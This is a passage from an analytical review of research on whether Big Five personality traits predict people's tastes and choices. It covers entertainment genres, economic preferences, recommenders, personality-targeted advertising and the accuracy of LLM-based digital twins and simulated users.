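| Aesthetic | classical music, art books, foreign films | openness: 0.38, 0.38 | 18%, 5% | 36%, 24% |
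| Dark | punk, heavy metal, horror | conscientiousness: −0.16, −0.17 | 18%, 15% | 25%, 26% |
| Thrilling | action, spy stories, war films | openness: −0.17, 0.09 | 20%, 6% | 24%, 7% |
| Cerebral | news, business, documentaries | openness: 0.15, 0.19 | 6%, 5% | 9%, 11% |

The Big Five added 9 or 10 percentage points on average to what age, sex and education explained. About one of those points would appear by chance, because the formula has five more numbers to fit. The gain ranged from about 18 points for Aesthetic entertainment to almost nothing for Thrilling entertainment online. For Thrilling entertainment, the two groups' correlations often had opposite signs, so a recommender using a rule learned from one group would have made wrong predictions for the other.

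People's mood on the day probably doesn't explain the better results, because the Oregon volunteers had described their personalities at least six years before they rated the genres. The results also don't depend on self-description. On another questionnaire, openness correlated with Aesthetic taste at 0.50 when people rated themselves and at 0.46 when acquaintances rated them.

Some of that correlation is unsurprising, because three of the ten openness statements on that questionnaire are about art, music or literature, and people who value art can be expected to like art books. When a list of adjectives replaced the statements, the correlation for self-ratings fell to 0.38, but the one for acquaintances' ratings hardly changed.

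Rentfrow and colleagues conclude that people seek entertainment that reflects their personalities. Their results for openness and agreeableness support the mirroring rule that Zhao and colleagues assumed in PACIFIC, but conscientiousness had no correlation stronger than 0.17, positive or negative, with any of the five tastes.

Self-reported liking for genre labels is only a rough guide to what people enjoy hearing. *Musical Preferences Predict Personality* reports that 22,252 people's reactions to unfamiliar musical excerpts predicted their traits, especially openness and extraversion, better than demographic facts alone. This confirms that the link between traits and musical taste doesn't depend only on genre labels, but predicting traits from reactions is less useful to a recommender than predicting reactions from traits. A system that already has someone's reactions to many pieces of music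 can use them directly to predict what else that person will like.

### Fans of different genres on Facebook

Small differences can look like useful rules when the sample is large. Cantador, Fernández-Tobías and Bellogín (2013), in *Relating Personality Types with User Preferences in Multiple Entertainment Domains*, analysed 53,226 Facebook users who had taken IPIP questionnaires through an app and "liked" at least one of 64 genres. They averaged the trait scores of each genre's fans on a scale from 1 to 5.

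Fans of country music averaged 3.64 on extraversion, and fans of metal averaged 3.37. If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is typical of such scales, a randomly chosen country fan would be more extraverted than a randomly chosen metal fan about 61 per cent of the time. Fans of other genres are indistinguishable by their traits. For example, fans of action films and comedies, two of the largest groups, differed by no more than 0.03 on any trait.

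The data contain 58,576 likes, barely more than one per person. Someone who liked metal may also have enjoyed country without saying so, which would make the genres' audiences look more distinct than they are. Cantador and colleagues call the study preliminary and report no significance tests.

Cantador and colleagues also extracted rules that combine several traits. One rule predicts that users high in openness and extraversion will prefer comedy if they are also agreeable, but horror if they are low in neuroticism. Such rules had a "confidence" of up to 100 per cent for the whole group of users, but the researchers produced them using only the 20 users per genre whose profiles were closest to the average for its fans. The published percentages imply that a typical rule applied to between four and ten people and was right for four or five of them. The horror rule also conflicts with the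 study's averages, in which horror fans were more neurotic than fans of comedy or action films.

### Facets and single questions

A trait's total score can hide facets that correlate with a preference in opposite directions. In the Oregon group, openness correlated at −0.24 with Communal taste, which includes liking romances and family films. Its creativity facet correlated at −0.31 and its reflection facet at +0.27. In the online group, the same facets correlated at −0.14 and +0.36, while total openness correlated at only 0.07. Somebody who saw only that total correlation would conclude that openness is unrelated to Communal taste.

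Two facets of extraversion also correlated with Communal taste in opposite directions. The correlation for friendliness was 0.25 in both groups, while the correlation for provocativeness was −0.22 in Oregon and −0.13 online. A system that stores only the five trait totals would give the same recommendation to Tom and Maya, the two people from the questionnaire example who both score 78 on extraversion. But Maya's much higher friendliness score suggests that she would enjoy a romantic comedy more than Tom would.

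Facets can also predict tastes better than whole traits do. Among the Oregon volunteers, the imagination facet correlated with Aesthetic taste at 0.58, compared with 0.38 for openness as a whole. The tenderness facet correlated with Communal taste at 0.49 in both groups, compared with 0.41 and 0.34 for agreeableness as a whole.

These are the best results out of 45 facets, and the highest of many correlations is usually partly luck. It is reassuring that the groups agreed on tenderness, but the online questionnaire left out imagination, so nobody could check the 0.58 in the online group. Some of the link with tenderness may also reflect sex differences, since women scored much higher than men on Communal taste. Rentfrow and colleagues controlled for age, sex and education when they tested the five totals, but did not report this test for the facets.

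Single questionnaire items can match a taste even more closely, as "Do not like poetry" does, but they too are noisier than totals, as the HEXACO retest study showed. Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, found that models using many separate items predicted life outcomes better than models using Big Five totals. Those outcomes weren't tastes, but the reason probably applies to tastes too. A total weights every item on its scale equally, while the best weights differ by outcome.

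Estimating those weights takes a lot of data. With 449 people, five useless predictors appear to explain about 1 per cent of the variance by chance, 45 about 10 per cent, and 120 about 27 per cent. A study this small can show how well 120 items predict a taste only if the researchers test the formula on new people, and even then the formula may be poor. A company with a million users could estimate the weights well.

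A five-number profile is therefore a poor format for storing questionnaire data, because nobody can recover the facets from it later. If users have answered 120 questions, the company can keep the answers and calculate traits and facets as needed. Five totals are still a sensible starting point for a small dataset.

### Risk, patience and generosity

People asked about their taste in entertainment may report whatever sounds respectable. Economists avoid this by paying people according to their choices. In *The Relationship between Economic Preferences and Psychological Personality Measures* (Becker, Deckers and colleagues, 2012), 489 students in Bonn chose between lotteries and safe payments, and between money today and more money in a year. They also decided how much to donate to charity, how much to entrust to a stranger and how much to pay to punish a partner who had let them down.

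Becker and colleagues compared six preferences with the Big Five and with locus of control, the belief that one's own actions determine what happens in one's life. Only 11 of the 36 correlations exceeded 0.1, and the largest was 0.20, between agreeableness and returning a stranger's trust. They then looked at about 1,000 German adults who had made similar choices about risk and delay, and at 14,243 members of a German household survey who had merely described their own preferences. The table gives some of the correlations:

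| Trait and preference | Students' choices | Adults' choices | Adults' self-descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreeableness and patience | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| Openness and willingness to take risks | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Extraversion and willingness to take risks | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness and altruism | 0.19 | – | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness and punishing or taking revenge | −0.15 | – | −0.38 |

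Correlations are much higher when both traits and preferences are measured by self-description. Some of the increase may be real, because a single experiment measures a preference imprecisely, and the survey often averaged answers over several years. But the questions also overlap in meaning. The survey measured altruism by asking how important it is "to be there for others", which could easily be an agreeableness item. It measured patience by asking whether people are generally impatient. An agreeable person may well think of being patient with other people, which has little to do with waiting a year for money.

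A language model that simulates users may learn from people's self-descriptions that agreeable people are patient, and apply this to choices for which the correlation between agreeableness and patience is close to zero or negative.

Becker and colleagues also looked for curved relationships that a correlation would miss, and found hardly any. Traits and preferences together explained about 60 per cent more of the variation in people's health, life satisfaction, wages, unemployment and education than either did alone, so each set of measures contains information that the other lacks. The researchers suggest that facets might match preferences more closely than the broad traits do, but they didn't test this.

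### Estimates that correct for error

Noisy measurement weakens correlations, so the true links may be stronger than these figures suggest. Jagelka (2023), in *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?*, tried to remove the noise from both sides. The data come from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of school, who made 55 choices between lotteries and 48 choices between earlier and later payments. Jagelka's model has three main parts:

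- **Traits.** It treats 38 measures of ability and personality as imperfect signs of four hidden quantities: cognitive ability, conscientiousness, extraversion and emotional stability. It gives more weight to the more informative measures.
- **Preferences that vary.** Each student has an average level of risk aversion and an average discount rate, which measures how much less a later payment is worth to them. The levels used in any one choice vary randomly around these averages.
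- **Mistakes.** Each student sometimes picks the option they like less. The average rate was 6 per cent.

When Jagelka added up answers and counted choices, the correlations between traits and preferences were as weak as those Becker and colleagues found. In the full model, sex, ability and the three traits together explained a quarter of the variation in risk aversion and 60 per cent in discount rates. Conscientiousness alone explained a third of the variation in discount rates.

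These effects are much larger, but they measure how well a person's error-free traits would predict that person's error-free preferences. A company has only a noisy questionnaire score, and the user's next choice will be noisy too.

The measure of conscientiousness also overlaps with the choice it predicts. The students never took a Big Five test, so Jagelka used survey questions that seemed to fit each trait. The ones for conscientiousness included questions about the ability to delay gratification, so it is unsurprising that they predict whether someone waits for a larger payment. In a follow-up study, the substitute measures had correlations of 0.47 to 0.69 with a Big Five questionnaire. Those correlations are respectable given the noise in both, but the substitute measure of conscientiousness could still reflect patience more than the standard one does.

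Ordinary measurement error also seems too small to explain the whole difference between the simple and the corrected results. Explaining a third of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. The personality questions had a retest correlation of about 0.7, and the estimated discount rates explained about 65 per cent of the differences in how often students chose the earlier payment. Errors of that size should reduce the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.39, which would still have been easy to see in the simple scores. The rest must come from something else, such as how the model weights the questions or its assumptions about how people choose.

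A newer study with a similar approach came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied risk preferences in Chinese schoolchildren with a model that separates preferences from guessing and from noise in deliberation, and found that psychological measures had only weak direct effects on the preferences themselves. A lecture abstract published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings describes the same pattern for a wider range of preferences, with traits and IQ mainly affecting how people responded to the measurement procedure and having less effect on the preferences.

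The samples differ in age and country, so both results could be right. But if traits mostly affect how carefully people choose, a personality profile would be more useful to a developer for judging how much to trust someone's ratings than for predicting what that person likes.

### Recommendations for new users

Recommender systems are a more practical test, because they can be useful without accounting for much of anyone's taste. A common method, collaborative filtering, finds users whose past ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. It fails for new users, who have no ratings. A system with everyone's Big Five scores can instead match new users to people with similar personalities.

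Cantador and colleagues describe two early attempts to base recommendations on how similar users' personalities are. Tkalčič and colleagues measured the distance between users' trait scores and got recommendations at least as good as those based on similar ratings. Hu and Pu used the correlation between two users' five scores, and found that combining this with ratings worked better than using ratings alone. Their measure ignores the overall level of the scores, so a user who scores 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 would count as identical to one who scores 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4.

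Fernández-Tobías and Cantador (2016) reported that, on large datasets of films, music and books, recommendation methods using personality performed 6 to 94 per cent better for completely new users. The suggestions were also 3 to 40 per cent more novel than a list of the most popular items.

These are relative improvements. If 5 in 100 suggestions were good before, a 94 per cent improvement would raise the number to nearly 10, and a 6 per cent improvement to 5.3. Either could be useful to a company that already has users' personality scores. It's less clear that new users should fill in a personality questionnaire, because they could rate films in the same few minutes.

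### Messages matched to a reader's traits

Advertisers have also tried tailoring the message to people's traits while keeping the product the same. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They targeted users whose likes suggested high or low extraversion or openness. Advertisements that matched the trait produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

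The baseline was again low in the extraversion experiment, which reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more serious objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook's software preferentially shows each advertisement to people who are likely to respond, so the people who saw matched and mismatched versions may have differed in other ways.

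Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader, but it is uncertain whether tailored messages are more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had tailored to personality traits, political values or moral concerns were more influential than untailored ones. The studies had 1,788 participants in total and relied largely on participants' own ratings of the messages.

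A larger trial that measured changes in opinion found no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political details shifted opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, and untailored ones by 6.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't use Big Five scores, so it doesn't rule out an effect of matching messages to traits. But political affiliation should be at least as relevant to a political argument as extraversion, and using it didn't help. Perhaps tailoring didn't help because GPT-4's best general argument already worked on most readers.

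### Many small effects and one person's next choice

Small correlations are arguably worth taking seriously. If a trait correlates at 0.1 with a taste, using it to guess whether each user is above or below average on that taste gives about 53 correct guesses in 100 instead of 50. That adds about 32,000 correct guesses across a million users, but only about three for one user who receives 100 recommendations.

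Small effects can also accumulate within one person. Suppose a trait correlates at *r* with each of *n* similar choices, such as picking the livelier of two films, and the choices correlate with one another at *ρ*. The correlation between the trait and the total number of lively films chosen is

$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With *r* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.05 and 50 choices, the correlation is 0.38. The trait therefore predicts moderately well how many lively films someone watches in a year. But it still correlates at only 0.1 with any single choice, which is what a recommender has to predict.

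A person's past choices soon predict the next one better than the trait does. Under the same assumptions, a count of five earlier choices predicts as well as the trait, and a count of 50 correlates with the next choice at 0.19. If the choices correlate with one another at 0.1, a single earlier choice is as informative as the trait. Personality is therefore most useful when few earlier choices are known, or when someone moves to a subject in which their earlier choices reveal little.

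People's preferences also vary from one moment to the next. In Jagelka's model, students who were one standard deviation more extraverted had a risk aversion coefficient about 0.12 lower. The average student's own coefficient varied between choices within the same experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

Outside experiments, people's reasons for choosing also vary. Rentfrow and colleagues suggest that people may want light entertainment when they are tired, something thrilling when they are bored, and factual material when they need to repair an appliance or cope with an illness. They didn't test this, but the appliance example is very likely right, because someone with a leaking washing machine needs repair instructions whatever they usually like to read. Schäfer and Mehlhorn similarly propose that what people use music for may explain their tastes better than personality does, though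 their meta-analysis didn't test this.

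## How closely profile-based simulated users match real people

Simple statistical formulas show only weak links between traits and tastes, but a language model might get more out of the same information. It can read hundreds of a person's answers, combine them with what it has learned about people in general, and predict that person's answer to a new question. Researchers call these simulations of real people digital twins, and startups already sell them.

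A simulated user can match the average answer to a question, which is enough to estimate what a population thinks. It is harder to match how one person's answer differs from the average, and an assistant needs to do this to treat two users differently. The usual measure of accuracy barely distinguishes between these two kinds of match.

### A predictor that looks accurate

Researchers usually take the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's, divide it by the length of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that is one point off scores 0.75. Suppose four people rate three statements, and a predictor gives everyone the average rating:

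| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Being late is rude | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I would share my medical records with an app | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I enjoy cooking | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Six of the twelve predictions are exactly right and six are one point off, so the accuracy is 0.875. The predictions correlate with each person's three answers at 0.81 on average, and at 1 for Ana, because most people object to lateness more than they like sharing medical records. But the predictions don't distinguish Ana from Ben. A better test correlates predictions with answers across people, one statement at a time. This predictor would fail that test because it predicts the same answer to a given statement for everyone.

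Big Five questionnaires have typical answers too. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a model given only people's demographics reached an accuracy of 0.779 on one such questionnaire. Age and sex are weak predictors of personality, so most of that accuracy probably comes from predicting typical answers.

### Twin-2K-500 and the Megastudy

The largest public test began when Toubia and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500*. The questions were spread over four waves and took each person 2.4 hours on average. More than half came from personality tests. The last wave repeated some earlier questions, which showed how consistently people answered. Simulated users, or "twins", built from each person's other answers predicted the repeated ones with an accuracy of 0.72, which is 88 per cent of people's accuracy in reproducing their own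 answers.

That looks close to the best possible result. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants to 19 new studies, known together as the Megastudy. These had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Peng and colleagues compared full twins with versions of the model that knew less:

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
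|---|---:|---:|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hours of questioning to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It improved the correlation more clearly, but 0.197 is still weak. A model given no information about the participants should have a correlation of zero. The 0.080 probably arises because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version. An earlier project that built twins from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, as in the example where Ana scored a perfect 1.

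The twins' average answer wasn't especially accurate either. It differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so it was about as informative as asking eight to ten people.

### Removing the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed both datasets and two others to separate knowledge of questions from knowledge of people. It first scored a predictor that, like the one in the example, answers each question with the average of other participants' answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this predictor scored 75.6 on Twin-2K-500, compared with 72.7 for the twins and 81.6 for people's own earlier answers. In the Megastudy, it scored 76.9 and the twins scored 75.8.

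The comparison is uneven because the language model never saw other people's answers to these questions. When nobody has answered a question, the model's guess may be the best available. But the result shows that a twin can come within 12 per cent of human consistency without knowing anything about the individual.

Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions:

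$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad \hat d_{pi} = \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i$$

Here *z* is person *p*'s answer to question *i*, *ẑ* is the prediction and *z̄* is the average answer. Ana's 5 for lateness becomes +1, and the prediction of 4 becomes 0. The squared correlation between *d* and *d̂* over all people and questions measures how much of the variation between people the predictions explain.

The twins explained 5.3 per cent on Twin-2K-500 and 4.4 per cent in the Megastudy. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04 per cent.

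### The retest ceiling

No predictor could explain all the variation, because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 of the questions again, typically about four weeks later. With the averages removed, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.612.

If each answer is the sum of a stable part and independent noise, the two answers share only the stable part, so their correlation equals that part's share of the variance. Under this assumption, 61.2 per cent of the variation between people is stable and 38.8 per cent is noise. The stable share is the retest ceiling, the most variation that any predictor could explain.

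Ahn and colleagues divide the stable signal into two parts. A person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others on every question accounts for 6.4 per cent of the variance. Another 54.8 per cent comes from tendencies tied to particular questions, such as Ana's strictness about lateness combined with her caution about medical records.

A person's own earlier answer also contains noise, so it explains less than the ceiling: about 37 per cent of the variance, the square of 0.612. The table compares this with other predictors on Twin-2K-500. The last column uses the bell-curve formula to convert each correlation into the chance of correctly guessing which of two people will give the higher answer.

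| Predictor | Variance explained | Guess is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average answer for everyone | 0% | 50% |
| Language model with the person's profile | 5% | 57% |
| Regression on the same records | 15% | 63% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 37% | 71% |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 61% | 79% |

The language model explained about 9 per cent of what it could have explained. It recovered roughly a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only a tenth of the question-specific signal. Ahn and colleagues estimate that it recovered 9 per cent of that signal in the Megastudy. This estimate is less certain because participants answered the questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to use the 61.2 per cent ceiling from Twin-2K-500. If the true ceiling were 50 per cent, the estimate would rise to about 12 per cent.

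The regression in the table helps explain the shortfall. It had an advantage over the language model because it was fitted to other participants' data, which show how the profile records relate to each answer. It explained nearly three times as much as the language model did, so the records contain useful information that the model didn't use. But the regression still reached only a quarter of the ceiling, so much of what makes people's answers distinctive may be missing from the records, even though they cover hundreds of questions.

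The model predicted answers to some questions far better than others. It recovered about a quarter of the question-specific signal on participants' own support for ten policies, but only about 1 per cent on the 29 questions unrelated to those policies. The profiles include political party and ideology, which are closely related to views on policy. In another of the datasets, which used GPT-3, predictions explained 21 per cent of the variation in ideology but 0.05 per cent of the variation in patriotism. A profile seems to predict answers well mainly when it already contains something close to them, and Big Five scores are rarely that close to a choice between two chatbot replies.

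### Richer profiles, other models and fine-tuning

Ahn and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy to see what each kind of information adds. The figures are percentages of the variation between people. The last two columns come from separate calculations, so they don't add up to the first.

| What the model knew | Total explained | General tendency recovered | Question-specific signal recovered |
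|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing about the person | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19 | 0.00 | 3.11 |
| Summary of psychological characteristics | 2.50 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Full profile | 4.44 | 1.55 | 4.31 |

None of these versions isolates Big Five scores. The summary comes closest, and it beat demographics by only 0.3 points. It helped the model predict who gives high answers in general, but not who gives a high answer to a particular question. The full profile added 2.25 points to demographics, but personality can't account for all of that gain, since the profile also includes cognitive tests and economic choices.

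The full profile's advantage also depends on the model's temperature setting. These four versions ran at temperature zero, which makes output as predictable as possible. At the default temperature, the summary explained more than the full profile, 3.7 per cent compared with 3.1.

Other models did about as well as GPT-4.1. With full profiles and default settings, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek explained between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 people's decisions about sharing data with chatbots and AI agents. The profiles included people's experience with AI and privacy attitudes, and in most of the studies their demographics. The best model matched 40.4 per cent of the answers, mostly on scales with four or five options. Some of those matches must come from the model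 giving typical answers. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped. Better reasoning can't supply facts that a profile leaves out, even though models have improved greatly since these tests.

Fine-tuning on human answers made GPT-4.1 worse at predicting how individuals differ. Peng and colleagues trained it on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the Megastudy, where it explained 2.3 per cent of the variation between people, down from 4.4 per cent before training. The overall range of its answers became more realistic, however. For a typical question, their spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread.

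A model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6 per cent of the variation in those studies but only 0.7 per cent in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, explained 1.8 per cent in those 40.

### Answering a Big Five questionnaire for someone else

A model that can't predict a person's answers to new questions might still predict their answers to the personality questionnaire. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and had each model fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those people. All of these models are fairly old by now.

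The models' answers weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models were most accurate for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or low scores, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other.

Average error hides this failure because most people score near the middle. If a trait runs from 1 to 5 and most people score between 2.5 and 3.5, a model that always answers 3 is at most half a point off for most people, but two points off for someone who scores 5. A standard assistant probably also suits people with extreme scores least, so they have the most to gain from personalisation.

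Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models people's actual trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4's questionnaire answers matched those scores most clearly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. The other models did less well, even though they had been given the scores the questionnaire was meant to measure. Researchers who define simulated users by Big Five scores therefore need to check that the model can answer a questionnaire consistently with those scores before asking it what such a person would prefer.

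### Varied preferences and real people

The simulated users in PersonalLLM don't stand for named individuals, so Zollo and colleagues instead examined how varied their preferences were. The weighted-mix users agreed on a favourite less often than the 500 written personas did, and they spread their choices over more of the eight responses to each prompt. On about 60 per cent of prompts, at least five responses were the favourite of at least one weighted-mix user, compared with 30 per cent for the personas. Group size may account for some of this gap, since there were 1,000 weighted-mix users and therefore twice as many chances for an unusual choice.

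Zollo and colleagues also choose how much the weighted-mix users differ from one another. They draw each user's ten weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that add up to 1. A parameter, α, controls how even the weights are. When α is very low, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population divides into ten kinds of user. When α is high, all users have similar weights and therefore similar tastes. The procedure doesn't determine which value of α produces users who resemble real people.

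The personas may agree partly because a single reward model judged responses for all of them, and such models learn mainly to recognise responses that people in general like. But Ahn and colleagues found too little variety in digital twins as well. For a typical question, the spread of the twins' answers was about 60 per cent of the human spread in both Twin-2K-500 and the Megastudy.

Zollo and colleagues put opinion-survey questions to the weighted-mix population and scored how closely the distribution of its answers matched that of Americans, with 1 as a perfect match. The population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original study of these questions. However, Ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for most demographic groups and did much better than a larger and more capable OpenAI model. Spreading answers widely seems to earn a good score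 on this measure, even without much understanding of the questions.

Personas can also be chosen so that the set as a whole resembles a human population. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more than 160,000 short descriptions of people, based on their blog posts, tweets or Reddit posts. A model then answered an IPIP Big Five questionnaire as each persona. The researchers favoured personas whose answers were more common among a million human respondents than among the other personas, then sampled from these so that the whole set resembled the human data.

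This brought the distribution of answers much closer to that of real people, which is useful for simulating how a population might respond to a policy. It doesn't show that any persona answers as its author would, because every measure of the population would stay the same if two personas swapped authors.

### From behaviour back to traits

A company could infer users' traits from their behavior instead of giving them a questionnaire. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, tested this on 46 Amazon shoppers who had agreed to have their browsing recorded and had reported their Big Five scores. For each action, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the alternatives the shopper could see and guessed from the choice what the shopper might be like. It then combined these guesses into a description of the person.

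Chen and colleagues tried three ways to get trait scores from such descriptions. In the questionnaire method, the model played the person and answered 90 personality items. In direct inference, it read the description and estimated the scores. Their own method generated seven different personalities that could each explain the same shopping, averaged their scores, and moved the result towards published population averages where the evidence was weak.

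| Method | Average error on a 1–5 scale | Average correlation with measured scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questionnaire | 0.945 | −0.103 |
| Direct inference | 0.945 | −0.008 |
| Seven personalities | 0.762 | 0.103 |
| Published averages for everyone | 0.836 | – |
| The 46 shoppers' own averages | 0.662 | – |

A sample of 46 people is too small to establish that the correlation shifted from systematically wrong with the questionnaire to directionally correct with Chen and colleagues' own method, as they describe it. The 95 per cent interval for their method runs from −0.05 to 0.26, and the questionnaire's correlation of −0.103, with a similar margin of error, is also compatible with zero.

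The lower error doesn't show much knowledge of individuals either. Moving uncertain guesses towards the average reduces error even when the guesses contain no information. Giving every shopper the group's average scores reduced error even more, though a company could do that only if it had already measured some of its users.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the standard methods fail because the model commits to one stereotype, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Shopping is also poor evidence of personality. People buy things because they have run out, there is a promotion or they are in a hurry, and they might choose differently an hour later.

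Results from film histories look much better. In *SimUSER* (2025), Bougie and Watanabe had GPT-4o-mini propose five personas for each user, then kept the one whose predicted ratings best separated that user's films from other people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of the inferred Big Five traits against users' measured scores was 0.279 with ten films and 0.155 with fifty.

Much of the apparent advantage of films over shopping disappears when the errors are put on the same scale. Dividing Chen and colleagues' errors by 4 gives 0.19 for their method and 0.17 for giving every shopper the group's average scores, which requires no knowledge of any individual. The film result of 0.155 is only slightly lower than 0.17. If the film viewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, giving everyone the average would produce an error of about 0.16. Films may still reveal more than shopping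 does, since people mostly choose them for pleasure, and openness in particular correlates with taste in entertainment.

The improvement from ten films to fifty is also too large to come from taste alone. Even a correlation of 0.38, the one between openness and Aesthetic taste, would reduce the typical error by only 7 or 8 per cent compared with guessing the average, whereas the error in SimUSER fell by 44 per cent. More likely, the model guessed extreme scores from few films and more moderate ones from many. Bougie and Watanabe don't report the correlation across users or the error from guessing the average, either of which would show whether the model could tell viewers' personalities apart.

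## Personality, past choices and real users of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users, or from people's tastes in things other than assistant replies, such as music and lotteries. The one experiment in which people judged ordinary assistant replies matched to their own personality had three participants. Larger studies have measured people's personalities and then had those people work with an assistant. Others have tried to infer users' preferences from their choices, without using personality labels.

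### Ratings by personality type

In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether people with different personality types find different language models helpful. They sorted 32 university students into Keirsey's four temperaments, which have the same retest problems as other types defined by score cutoffs. Rationals are supposed to be analytical problem-solvers, Idealists imaginative and driven by values, Guardians responsible organisers, and Artisans adaptable and fond of action. In each group of eight, four students used GPT-4 and four used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which model they had.

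Each student did four tasks with the model's help. They counted applicants in a spreadsheet of 500 student loans, wrote two short poems, improved an email asking a professor for leniency, and identified a lost city from clues. After each task they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the average for GPT-4 first and for Claude second:

| Group | Loan data | Poems | Email | Lost city | All tasks |
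|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rationals | 3.75, 2.75 | 4.5, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 3.5 | 4.31, 3.56 |
| Idealists | 2.75, 4.25 | 3.75, 4.5 | 3.5, 4.25 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3.63, 4.38 |
| Guardians | 3.5, 1.75 | 4.25, 4.25 | 4.25, 4.25 | 3.25, 4.25 | 3.81, 3.63 |
| Artisans | 3.75, 3.25 | 3.75, 3.5 | 3.25, 3.5 | 4, 4 | 3.69, 3.56 |

Yunusov and colleagues conclude that Rationals strongly prefer GPT-4 and Idealists prefer Claude, but nobody used both models. Each preference is a difference between four people's ratings of one model and four other people's ratings of the other. If one student had rated every task 2 points lower, the average of those four people's ratings would have fallen by 0.5, which is two-thirds of the gap between the models for either personality type.

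The study reports no significance tests. It uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and reports values of 1.31 for Rationals and 1.44 for Idealists. A value of 0.8 usually counts as large. However, treating each group's four task averages as the data reproduces both figures exactly, so the calculation seems to use the spread between tasks when it should use the spread between people. With the published spread of individual ratings, *d* is roughly 0.6 for Rationals and 0.8 for Idealists.

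The study also has 16 combinations of group and task, with so few people in each that some large gaps will appear by chance. The largest gap in the table comes from Guardians, who are not one of the two groups in the conclusion. They rated GPT-4 1.75 points above Claude on the loan data task but 1 point below it on the lost city task. Being organised and responsible, as Guardians are meant to be, does not obviously explain that reversal.

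Luck with prompts may explain some of the Guardians' low ratings of Claude. On the loan data, students who wrote short prompts (122 words on average) were more likely to get the right answer than those who wrote long ones (322 words), often because the long prompts contained much of the spreadsheet. If two of the four Guardians using Claude happened to paste the data into their prompts, their low ratings would reflect wrong answers and have little to do with temperament.

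Across all students, GPT-4 and Claude had almost identical average ratings (3.87 and 3.85). Yunusov and colleagues take this as a sign that overall ratings hide differences between personality types. But two equally good models would produce the same pattern if ratings varied randomly between small groups. Having every student use both models would be a much stronger test, because it would cancel out differences in how generously people rate.

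### Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's

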